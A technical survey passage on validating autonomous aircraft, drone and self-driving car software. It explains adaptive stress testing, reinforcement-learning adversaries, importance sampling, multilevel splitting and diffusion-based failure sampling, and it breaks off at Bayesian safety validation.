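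The researchers treated each waypoint as a step. The adversary's seeds determine the distance and direction to the next waypoint and the wind there. The predictor runs only once, when the plan is complete, because running it on every partial plan would have taken too much computation. Rollouts normally use only random seeds, but at the halfway point of each rollout the researchers inserted the best seed found so far.

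The main failure they looked for was an inconsistency in a turn, where the arc length in the predictor's output differs from the length calculated from the turn's geometry. The miss distance becomes negative after a failure and keeps falling as the error grows, which separates severe inconsistencies from mild ones. The reward is 100 × (log p − d) for a failing run and log p − d for a safe run, where p is the likelihood of the plan and d is the miss distance.

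Multiplying by 100 raises the reward only if log p − d is positive. For a failure with log p = −10 and d = −2, the reward is −800. A safe run with the same likelihood and a miss distance of 1 has a reward of −11, so the search would favor the safe run. The paper notes that this reward may not suit other problems.

Tree search found more failures, and more likely ones, than direct Monte Carlo or the cross-entropy method. This comparison is more demanding than the one in the collision avoidance tests, because the cross-entropy method also learns from earlier runs. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) presents the method as a complement to the tests that certification requires. During development, engineers had checked the predictor against a database of predefined routes, which can reveal only the failures that those routes trigger. The thesis also defines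 miss distances for other defects, such as disconnected path segments and kinks between segments.

Small drones would require changes to nearly every part of the aircraft tests. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft that can tell a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend, with lower vertical rates than the airliner version. The failure event also has to change, because the limits of 500 feet and 100 feet suit the size of crewed aircraft. Researchers have proposed smaller limits for drones, so counts of near mid-air collisions under the two definitions would not be comparable. The disturbance model needs its own sources, such as maps of the infrastructure that drones fly along, and designers may have to rely on expert judgement for new kinds of aircraft.

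Turning also makes coordination harder. Two aircraft following vertical instructions should always move in opposite directions, but the right combination of turns depends on how they meet. They should turn the same way if they meet head-on and opposite ways if one is overtaking the other, and the best choice is less clear when their paths cross. ACAS Xu, a related version for unmanned aircraft, uses a separate precomputed table to choose which coordination message to send.

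## Reinforcement learning adversaries and the driving tests

A tree search cannot reuse what earlier searches found, so Lee and colleagues had to run a new one for each aircraft encounter. The researchers who first applied adaptive stress testing to driving replaced the tree search with a neural network that chooses the disturbances. Training the network takes many simulations, but the trained network can also choose disturbances for starting points that did not occur in training.

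### How a neural policy replaces the tree

The network represents a *policy*, a rule that turns an observation into an action. In Koren and colleagues' first driving tests, the observation is the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the adversary draws the six numbers in each pedestrian's disturbance. Training also sets the standard deviations, which are the same for every observation. Unlike a search over seeds, this adversary can slightly adjust a disturbance that almost caused a collision.

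The adversary improves by *policy gradients*. It simulates a batch of runs and estimates the *advantage* of each disturbance, which is how much better the run turned out than runs from that situation usually do. For a disturbance a drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the update moves the mean in proportion to

advantage × (a − μ) / σ².

Suppose μ is 0, the adversary draws an acceleration of 0.15, and the pedestrian ends the run 0.8 metres from the car instead of the usual 1.5. With a penalty of 1,000 per metre, the advantage is about 700, so the mean moves towards 0.15. If the pedestrian had ended farther away than usual, the mean would have moved below 0. The network uses the same weights in every situation, so each update also changes the disturbances it produces in similar situations.

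Advantage estimates are noisy, and one large update in the wrong direction can ruin a policy. Koren and colleagues therefore used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the distribution of disturbances can move in one update. Some later work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the same purpose.

### The pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues compared the policy with tree search in three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, roughly at the kerb. In the second, she starts 4 metres away. The third is the same as the first but adds another pedestrian crossing from the other side. All the pedestrians have an initial speed of 1.4 metres per second.

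A run that ends without a collision loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 per metre between the car and the pedestrian. Each step before the end loses log(1 + M) points, where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance. A collision adds no penalty, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Tree search: score without sensor noise | Policy: simulator steps | Policy: score |
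|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres away | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The policy scored better than tree search in every scenario. Much of the gap comes from sensor noise, which contributed little to these collisions. The policy learned to keep the noise near zero, while tree search could only draw seeds, each of which adds some noise. In the third scenario, a single seed also sets the actions of both pedestrians, so tree search could not make one pedestrian's actions less extreme without changing the other's.

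Koren and colleagues conclude that the policy finds more likely failures, but their scores are a poor guide to likelihood. A penalty of log(1 + M) favours single large disturbances even more than a penalty of M would. Two steps at a distance M of 2 incur the same total penalty as one step at a distance of 8. The pedestrians' paths are better evidence for the conclusion. In the first scenario, tree search made the pedestrian almost stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the policy found a smoother path that needed less acceleration.

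Koren and colleagues also state that the policy needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. For tree search, they multiplied the average of 100 searches by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. They do not describe a similar adjustment for the policy. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision in the three scenarios. Compared with a single search, the policy needed one-sixth as many steps in the first scenario and one-sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second, where the pedestrian hardly needs to be disturbed.

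### One policy for many starting points

The first policy needed access to the simulator's internal state and could be trained for only one starting point at a time. Koren and Kochenderfer removed both limitations in 2019 with a *recurrent* network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the five numbers that describe the start of the run: the pedestrian's position in two dimensions, the car's distance from the crosswalk, and the speed of each. Every training run begins from a random combination of these five numbers.

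To compare methods, they split each number's range in half, which gives 32 boxes, and tested the centre of each box. The first three methods in the table ran separately for each centre. The last is the general policy, which trained on random starting points from the whole range.

| Method | Centres with a collision, out of 32 | Average score of those collisions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.9 | −145.8 |
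| Separate policies that observe the simulator's state | 29 | −229.8 | −139.4 |
| Separate recurrent policies | 30 | −236.3 | −125.5 |
| One general recurrent policy | 25 | −148.5 | −98.9 |

The general policy found the best collision and settled on its result after about 100 iterations, while the separate recurrent policies were still improving after 500. But it found no collision from seven of the box centres, compared with two for the separate recurrent policies. The averages include only successes, so missing the hardest centres would also have improved its average. When Koren and Kochenderfer sampled starting points throughout each box and kept the best result, the general policy found a collision in all 32 boxes. Each box therefore contains a failure, which is often what a tester wants to know. Separate searches quickly become impractical on a finer grid, since splitting each number's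 range into three already gives 243 boxes.

### Searching without a distance score

All these policies learned from the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Without it, safe runs differ only in the penalty for their disturbances, so the policy learns to leave the pedestrian undisturbed and finds no collision if an undisturbed pedestrian crosses safely.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tried a remedy from video games in which rewards are rare. Go-Explore keeps a pool of points that earlier runs have reached, called cells, and repeats four steps:

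1. Choose a cell at random, favouring cells with a high estimated value and few visits.
2. Return to it by replaying the disturbances that led there.
3. Continue the run with random disturbances.
4. Add any new cells to the pool, and replace an old cell if the new run reached it with a better score or in fewer steps.

In the original games, a cell is a compressed picture of the game's state. A black-box simulator's state is hidden, so Koren and Kochenderfer identified each cell by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Two runs can therefore share a cell even when the pedestrian is in the road in one and still on the pavement in the other.

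The experiments compared tree search, a neural policy and Go-Explore on three versions of the crosswalk, with 100 iterations for each method. In the easy version, the score included the distance, and an undisturbed pedestrian would be hit. All three methods found collisions, and the neural policy found the one with the best score. In the medium version, the pedestrian started farther away, a collision required unusual disturbances, and the score did not include the distance. Tree search and Go-Explore both found collisions, with tree search finding the better one, but the neural policy found none. The hard version divided the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50, and only Go-Explore found a collision.

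Go-Explore and tree search drew their random disturbances uniformly from the allowed range, while the policy drew from a Gaussian. Larger random disturbances may explain part of the success of Go-Explore and tree search, but the comparison did not include a purely random search to measure how much.

Comparing a method with random testing can change how effective it appears. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated earlier experiments by Haq and colleagues and found that the reinforcement learning adversary did about as well as random testing. One reason was that the adversary targeted several requirements at once, including some that were almost impossible to violate but still gave high rewards. The other was that its learning algorithm, Q-learning, did not treat similar situations as repeats. The replication's follow-up experiments used a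 single requirement, that the car keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and added a neural network.

The collisions Go-Explore finds tend to score poorly because the disturbances leading to them are largely random. Koren and Kochenderfer improved them with the *backward algorithm*, which trains a policy from one example of a failure. Training starts near the end of the failing run, when the pedestrian is only a few disturbances away from the collision. The starting point then moves gradually back towards the beginning, so the policy never has to discover a long sequence at once. Because the policy keeps trying random variations, it can find a better failure than the example.

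The backward algorithm improved every failure that the three methods had found. In the easy version, where the best possible score is zero, it came very close to zero when it started from the failures found by tree search and the neural policy. However, it used batches ten times as large as the original searches did, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra simulation.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

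A simulator that runs the full driving software and generates realistic sensor data can be too slow for thousands of training iterations. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search for failures in a simplified simulator, then use the backward algorithm to adapt those failures to the detailed one.

They changed the algorithm to avoid wasting steps in the high-fidelity simulator. Training begins 10 steps before the end of the example, and the starting point moves back 4 steps whenever a batch contains a failure. If the algorithm reaches a batch limit without finding a failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the example as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator. Rejecting an example often takes few steps, since the first training runs are short.

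The researchers built four pairs of simulators from the crosswalk scenario. The table shows how many steps in the detailed simulator each method took to find a collision. The fourth column is for the backward algorithm when it started with the policy trained in the less detailed simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new policy | Backward algorithm, existing policy | Steps in the cheap simulator |
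|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth the sensor data | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No model of the laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The time saved depends on how much faster a fast step is than a detailed one. In the third case, 112,000 fast steps saved about 42,000 detailed ones, which reduces the total time only if a detailed step takes at least 2.7 times as long. The difference can be far greater in practice. In a further test with NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps over 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a typical direct search would take more than four and a half days. The researchers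 did not run a direct search in DriveSim, and the system under test was still the simple crosswalk driver, not industrial driving software.

Starting with the existing policy is faster but less reliable. Koren and colleagues report several cases, not in the table, where the existing policy found no failure but a new one did. They suspect that the existing policy's standard deviations had shrunk so far that it no longer tried enough variations. They recommend trying the existing policy first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

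Every search of this kind looks near failures that already exist in the low-fidelity simulator, so it may miss a collision that occurs only because of a reflection in the laser sensor and has no counterpart there. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find an instructive failure, but they warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the failure probability.

### Repeated crashes and blameless cars

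In two of the three original crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Only the second scenario revealed a fault an engineer could fix, the car's late response to pedestrians who step off the kerb. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward in two separate ways, one to find crashes the car is responsible for and one to find different kinds of crash.

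The researchers assigned blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance based on the speeds and braking abilities of those involved. With no reaction time, a car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop for a pedestrian ahead of it. At 25 miles per hour and the researchers' chosen braking rate of 0.7 times gravity, this is 9.1 metres. Once the pedestrian is too close both along the road and across it, the car must brake hard enough if the distance along the road became unsafe last, or avoid steering towards her if the distance across it did.

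A collision counts as a failure under the new reward only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. Corso and colleagues trained one policy with the ordinary reward and another with the new one, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the most common collision was one in which the car had done nothing wrong, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise prevented the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

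The verdict depends on the rules' settings. If the car needs half a second to react and may accelerate slightly in that time, the safe distance grows from 9.1 to 15.6 metres. Corso and colleagues advise choosing these values carefully in industrial use. Their reward formula also appears to contain a sign error, because it lowers the reward for safe runs as the car's behaviour becomes more improper, when they intend to raise it.

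To find more varied failures, they added a bonus for collisions that differ from those already found. The program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each, and measures the mean distance between corresponding positions in two paths. They tried this with tree search in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. With the ordinary reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian approaching a stopped car. With the bonus, 15 of the 25 did. In 4 others the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car came too close to the first.

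The bonus measures distance between paths, so it can also reward the same mistake elsewhere on the road. It also changes the goal of the search, because an unusual collision can now score higher than a more likely one. The researchers left combining the two rewards to future work.

Experts can also judge directly which situations are dangerous. Du and Driggs-Campbell (*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, 2023) had people label moments from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or not, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The search still begins at the ordinary starting point, but is rewarded at each step for reaching moments the network rates as dangerous. When the network is uncertain, the reward depends more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

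This reward has no term for probability because the researchers had no good model of how often drivers choose each of the five manoeuvres available to the other vehicles, such as braking or changing lanes. The search therefore looks for especially dangerous failures instead of likely ones. In one of two starting situations, the median share of steps that were unsafe under the RSS rules was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided by distance alone.

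An alternative that used no human labels performed little better than the distance. It rated a moment as critical when the car's value estimate was much higher for its best action than for its average action. Du and Driggs-Campbell explain that this measure fails just before an unavoidable crash, when all the car's actions look equally bad.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A developer needs a crash rate as well as examples of crashes to show that a car is safe enough. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary for this purpose in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. It controls the surrounding vehicles, which follow a model of ordinary traffic nearly all the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments.

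Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are rare. In a policy gradient method, each step's update makes the action taken slightly more or less likely, depending on how the run ended. A vehicle changing lanes far from the car under test has no effect on whether that car crashes, but the step still produces an update. Although these updates average to zero, together they add enough noise to hide the updates from the few steps that matter.

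*Dense* reinforcement learning removes these steps from the training data. At each moment, a *criticality measure* gives a cautious upper estimate of the chance that the car will crash within a short time, such as one second. Training skips moments at which this estimate is zero and joins the remaining ones together. Feng and colleagues describe a crash in which a vehicle cuts in and forces the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changes lanes and causes the crash. Training skips the 28 uncritical steps in between, so the reward for the crash passes directly back to the cut-in that set it up. Since the deleted steps contribute nothing on average, deleting them reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value.

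To test this, the researchers trained an adversary simply to cause crashes. It controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with 33 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second, so there were more than a trillion combinations per step. Deleting uncritical moments removed 80.5% of all runs and 99.3% of all steps. The dense version, trained on what remained, learned to increase the crash rate, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

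Feng and colleagues correct for the adversary with importance sampling, weighting each run by the ratio of its probability in ordinary traffic to its probability in the adversary's traffic. Suppose a driver would cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001, and the adversary makes the driver cut in with probability 0.5. If everything else in the run follows the ordinary model, a crash in that run counts as 0.002 of a crash. The weighted average equals the ordinary crash rate in expectation, provided that the adversary can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. Under that condition, a poorly trained adversary makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

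The training reward follows from the same weights. A run without a crash earns zero, and a run with one earns

−(weight under the adversary being trained) × (weight under the adversary that produced the run).

The average reward over the training runs is the negative of the mean square of the weighted crash count, so the adversary with the highest reward gives the estimate with the lowest variance. A fixed adversary produces the training runs. When the researchers let the learning adversary produce its own training runs, it caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

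A test is a drive over a fixed distance or through a fixed section of road. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests against the adversary, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the adversary | Speedup |
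|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation: three lanes, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulation: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Test track: motorway | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Test track: urban roads | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The same adversary also sped up the tests of a second simulated car by a factor of about 1,000 without retraining.

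For the track tests, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre motorway track and at Mcity, an urban test site in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car's position and sent the simulated vehicles' positions to its driving software. The car could therefore react to a vehicle that cut in, and "crash" into it, without danger.

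The speedup of 10³ to 10⁵ in the paper's abstract covers both kinds of test. The simulations are all near 10³, and only the track tests reach 10⁵. The figure of 25 million ordinary track tests must come from a formula, since nobody drove that many. For a crash probability of p, the required precision takes about 30/p ordinary tests, which gives the 190 million in the first row. On the tracks, p is estimated from the 156 or 117 weighted tests. If the true p is twice the estimate, ordinary testing would need half as many tests and the speedup would halve.

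The same arithmetic helps explain the gap between simulation and track. Reaching that precision in 156 tests would have required at least 25 or so crashes, or about one in every six tests, compared with one in 300 in the two-lane simulation. The adversary evidently had many more opportunities to cause a crash on the tracks, so the figure of 10⁵ may not apply to other roads.

Feng and colleagues also checked the method against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. The weighted rates of four types of crash, the speed differences at impact and several measures of near misses all agreed within the precision of the data. However, at the crash rate they report, the ordinary tests would contain only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a moderate bias in any one type. The near misses are a stronger check because they are more common.

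A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), extends the training by starting runs in critical situations instead of waiting for them to arise. It again passes the reward back only through critical moments.

### The realism of simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if it has the same expected value as testing in their model of ordinary traffic. They built that model from large sets of recorded driving and treat its results as representative of real roads. They show that testing with the adversary reproduces the model's crash rate, but they do not compare the model's crash rate with that of real traffic. The model covers only road layout and moving vehicles, so it has no crashes caused by heavy rain or a missing road sign. They suggest that similar data could extend it to weather.

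Learned drivers could supply richer traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained simulated road users by self-play, meaning that they learned by driving among copies of themselves. In 10,000 scenes they had not seen in training, they reached their goals 99.8% of the time and collided or left the road in less than 0.8% of cases.

These figures measure competence, not realism. A disturbance model has to reproduce human drivers' mistakes at about the rate they occur. An agent trained to reach its goal without crashing isn't rewarded for looking at a phone or misjudging a gap, so it may leave out the behaviour that a safety test most needs.

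Its remaining errors may also be far too frequent. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles. Even if each of the 10,000 scenes covered a full mile, an incident rate of 0.8% would be about 4,000 times as high, although some of those incidents are road departures rather than collisions. If such agents served as the disturbance model, a search for the most likely failure could return the agents' driving errors instead of a weakness in the car. To rule this out, a tester would have to compare the agents' near misses with those in recorded traffic, using measures such as time to collision or the gap between bumpers.

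## From found failures to a failure probability

Feng and colleagues could estimate a crash rate from the crashes an adversary caused because they knew how much more likely the adversary had made each one. Without that information, a tester has only the share of runs that end in failure, which depends as much on the search as on the system under test.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the adversary adds errors to the truck's measurement of its position. Direct Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the collision probability below about 0.15%. A trained adaptive stress testing policy caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. With the same truck software,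 96% of runs during tuning ended in a collision at one learning rate and 3% at another.

A higher share of failures does not necessarily mean a more dangerous situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car crossing an intersection while noise distorts its measurements of one other car. They first ran about 771 million direct Monte Carlo simulations, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. They then trained two adversaries to choose the noise, one using the cross-entropy method and the other using a diffusion model, a type of neural network explained below.

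| Other car arrives from | Collisions per million ordinary runs | Diffusion model: runs with a collision | Cross-entropy method: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

At the intersection, collisions are about 520 times as likely when the other car comes from the north as from the south, but the diffusion model caused them 44 times as often when the car came from the south. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) includes the failure rate found by an adaptive stress testing search among its risk metrics for self-driving cars. The intersection results suggest that such a metric could rank the riskier of two cars as the safer one.

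### When the search finds nothing

The cross-entropy method ran for about 32 hours on the southern case and found no collision, but direct Monte Carlo found 1,028. An unsuccessful search bounds the failure probability only if the tester knows how much of the disturbance model's probability lies near the tested inputs and knows that untested inputs near a passing one also pass.

Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage. Dispersion is the size of the largest gap between tested inputs, and star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests fill the space. Both measure distance or volume instead of probability, so a small gap can still contain most of the failures. Good coverage is also hard to achieve in many dimensions. For a crosswalk run with 300 random numbers, testing every combination of just two values for each number would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests.

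For random runs without a failure, the survey gives an upper bound on the failure probability from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. The bound is valid but very loose for rare events. After 30,000 runs without a failure, it is 0.8% at 95% confidence, while the rule of three gives 0.01%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability from guided runs. Let p(x) be the probability of a disturbance sequence under the disturbance model, and q(x) its probability under the adversary's distribution, called the *proposal*. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x) over all failing sequences. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

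P = sum over failing x of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)].

This is the average over runs from the proposal, counting each failing run as its weight p(x)/q(x) and each safe run as 0. To estimate it, the tester draws N runs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. With continuous disturbances, p and q are densities, but their units cancel in the ratio, so the result is a true probability.

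In the earlier five-step example, a car swerves with probability 0.1 at each step and crashes after two swerves in a row, which happens in 3.7% of runs. If the adversary raises the probability of a swerve to 0.5, 59% of runs end in a crash. A crash caused by swerves at steps 1 and 2 has a weight of (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04. If the car keeps its course for three steps and then swerves twice, the weight is (0.9/0.5)³ × 0.04 = 0.23. Averaging the weights over all runs, with runs that don't crash counted as zero, again gives 3.7%. This takes about one-fourteenth as many runs as direct Monte Carlo for the same precision.

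The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under the disturbance model. Every weight then equals the failure probability P, so a single run gives the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing P, so practical algorithms try to approximate the proposal.

### A missed kind of failure

The weights cannot correct for failures that the proposal never draws. A car might have two kinds of crash, A with probability 1 in 10,000 and B with probability 9 in 10,000. An adversary that has learned only about A might produce it in half of all runs, with a weight of 0.0002, and produce B in one run in a million, with a weight of 900.

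After 1,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen only A. The estimate will be about 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 3%, while the true probability is ten times higher. In about one experiment in 1,000, B does occur, and the estimate jumps to 0.9. The estimator is unbiased because these results average out to the correct value over many experiments, but 999 testers out of 1,000 would report the low estimate and have no reason to doubt it.

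Corso and colleagues advise looking for large weights or a small *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. This check can reveal an uneven proposal, but it cannot detect B if no run includes it. The tester can cap every weight at 10 by drawing a tenth of the runs from the disturbance model itself. This rules out an estimate of 0.9, but B still appears in only about 9% of experiments with 1,000 runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed margin of error for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees generally require a limit on the weights, which may be hard to justify if the tester doesn't know about B.

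The cross-entropy method is a common way to build a proposal. The version used for falsification refits its distribution to the runs with the lowest robustness. To estimate a failure probability, the method must also weight each of those runs by p(x)/q(x), which moves the distribution towards failures that are likely under the disturbance model, not just severe ones. The method lowers the robustness threshold in stages, typically keeping between 1% and 20% of the runs each time, until the threshold reaches failure. A final weighted batch of runs gives the estimate.

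The distribution is usually a Gaussian, which has a single peak and so fits separate groups of failures poorly. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several groups. Wang and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by. The cross-entropy method covered only 24% of the real failures when the other car came from the west. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models.

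### Weights over many steps

In a run with many steps, the weight is a product with one factor per step:

w = [p(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] × … × [p(xₙ | sₙ) / q(xₙ | sₙ)].

Small differences between the proposal and the disturbance model therefore multiply. Suppose that 300 of the Gaussian numbers in a run have no effect on whether it fails, but the adversary shifts the mean of each by 0.2 standard deviations. Each shift multiplies the mean square of the weights by exp(0.2²), or about 1.04, and all 300 multiply it by exp(12), or about 160,000. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows by at least that factor. The shifts also multiply each failure's weight by a factor that averages 1 but is typically only about 0.0025. Most of the total comes from a few runs with very large weights, so a small sample will usually give an estimate that is much too low.

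*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* states that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a well-designed proposal can reduce it. Feng and colleagues' adversary follows the model of ordinary traffic at uncritical moments, so each of those moments contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight.

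### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events and needs no formula for the proposal distribution. The tester chooses decreasing robustness thresholds, the last of which marks failure. The failure probability is the probability that a run gets below the first threshold, times the probability that it gets below the second given that it got below the first, and so on through the last threshold.

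In the adaptive version that Corso and colleagues describe, one stage works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and sort them by robustness.
2. Keep the 100 lowest and set the next threshold at the highest robustness among them.
3. Copy these runs until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make small random changes to the disturbances in each copy, accepting them in a way that preserves the disturbance model's probabilities and rejecting any that take the run back above the threshold.

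If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, each stage's estimate has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six variances add up to about 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Direct Monte Carlo with N runs has a relative variance of about 1/(10⁻⁶ × N), so it needs about 18 million runs to match the precision of these 6,000. Reducing its error to 10% would take 100 million runs, in line with the general rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026).

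In practice the runs are not independent, because the 1,000 copies in each later stage descend from only 100 runs. If the random changes are too small or too few, many copies remain nearly identical and the error exceeds 23%. More changes make the copies less alike, but each one requires a simulation. Making ten changes per copy raises the total from 6,000 simulations to 51,000, still far below 18 million.

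A poor robustness score does more harm. If a requirement about gears gives every safe run the same score, there are no intermediate thresholds. If the score is misleading, the early stages discard the runs that would have led to failure. At the crosswalk, for example, ranking runs by distance may discard the one in which the pedestrian dashes out late. Chance can also eliminate a whole kind of failure. If on average one run in the first 1,000 comes close to that kind of failure, there is a 37% chance that none does, and the later stages may never find it. The estimate is then too low, as with a proposal that misses B.

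### Sampling from the distribution of failures

A proposal that resembled the whole distribution of failures would avoid most of these problems. This distribution assigns density p(x)/P to each failing trajectory and zero to each safe one. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from it even when P is unknown. The algorithm repeatedly generates a candidate trajectory and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of its density to that of the current trajectory, and P cancels in this ratio.

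*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the density, and runs several chains to find different kinds of failure. The method needs a simulator that can supply gradients, so it does not work on a black box.

*State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a black-box alternative. It trains a neural network to choose the mean and spread of the disturbance in each state, using trajectories from a Markov chain as training data. Safe trajectories have zero density, so nothing would guide a chain that starts among them toward failures. The method therefore replaces the sharp boundary between safe and failing trajectories with a smooth curve during training. In one experiment, a controller balanced a pendulum against random twisting forces. The pendulum never leaned past the failure angle in 200 runs from the disturbance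 model. The 200 runs from the trained proposal included failures on both sides, because the network had learned to push the pendulum the way it was already leaning.

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains one to generate disturbances that lead to a chosen robustness. The method, DiFS, starts with runs from the disturbance model, then alternates between training on the runs with the lowest robustness and generating new runs closer to failure.

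The rarest failure tested was in a simulated lunar lander with 400 noisy measurements per run. The lander misses its landing pad with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this probability took two billion direct simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. Each method in the table trained on 100,000 simulations.

| Method | Generated runs that fail | Real failures covered |
|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% |
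| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method, two Gaussians | 0% | none |

Adaptive stress testing produced the most failures, but nearly all of them were alike, so the trained policy is a poor proposal distribution for estimating the failure probability.

Coverage is a demanding test, but computing it requires a large sample of real failures, which a tester of a new system lacks. It also varies widely. At the intersection, Wang and colleagues' diffusion model covered 90% of failures when the other car came from the north and 43% when it came from the west. Without the direct simulations, nobody could have told which case had the higher coverage.

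On the commercial truck, DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can, and attributed the other five to the planner. The average log density was −1,491 for DiFS and −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, although only adaptive stress testing explicitly searches for the most likely failure. Runs stop at the collision, so differences in run length may explain part of this gap.

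Even a perfect sample of failures does not show how often failures happen. Two cars could crash in the same ways and in the same proportions, while one crashes a thousand times as often. To estimate the failure probability, a tester also needs the density with which the diffusion model generates each run, which is used to calculate the run's importance weight. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* mentions that diffusion models may be able to provide this density, but its experiments compare only the sampled failures.

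### Bayesian safety validation

If a few numbers describe each test, a tester can map the failing region directly. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure for every input. It needs only pass/fail results. Each iteration adds three tests:
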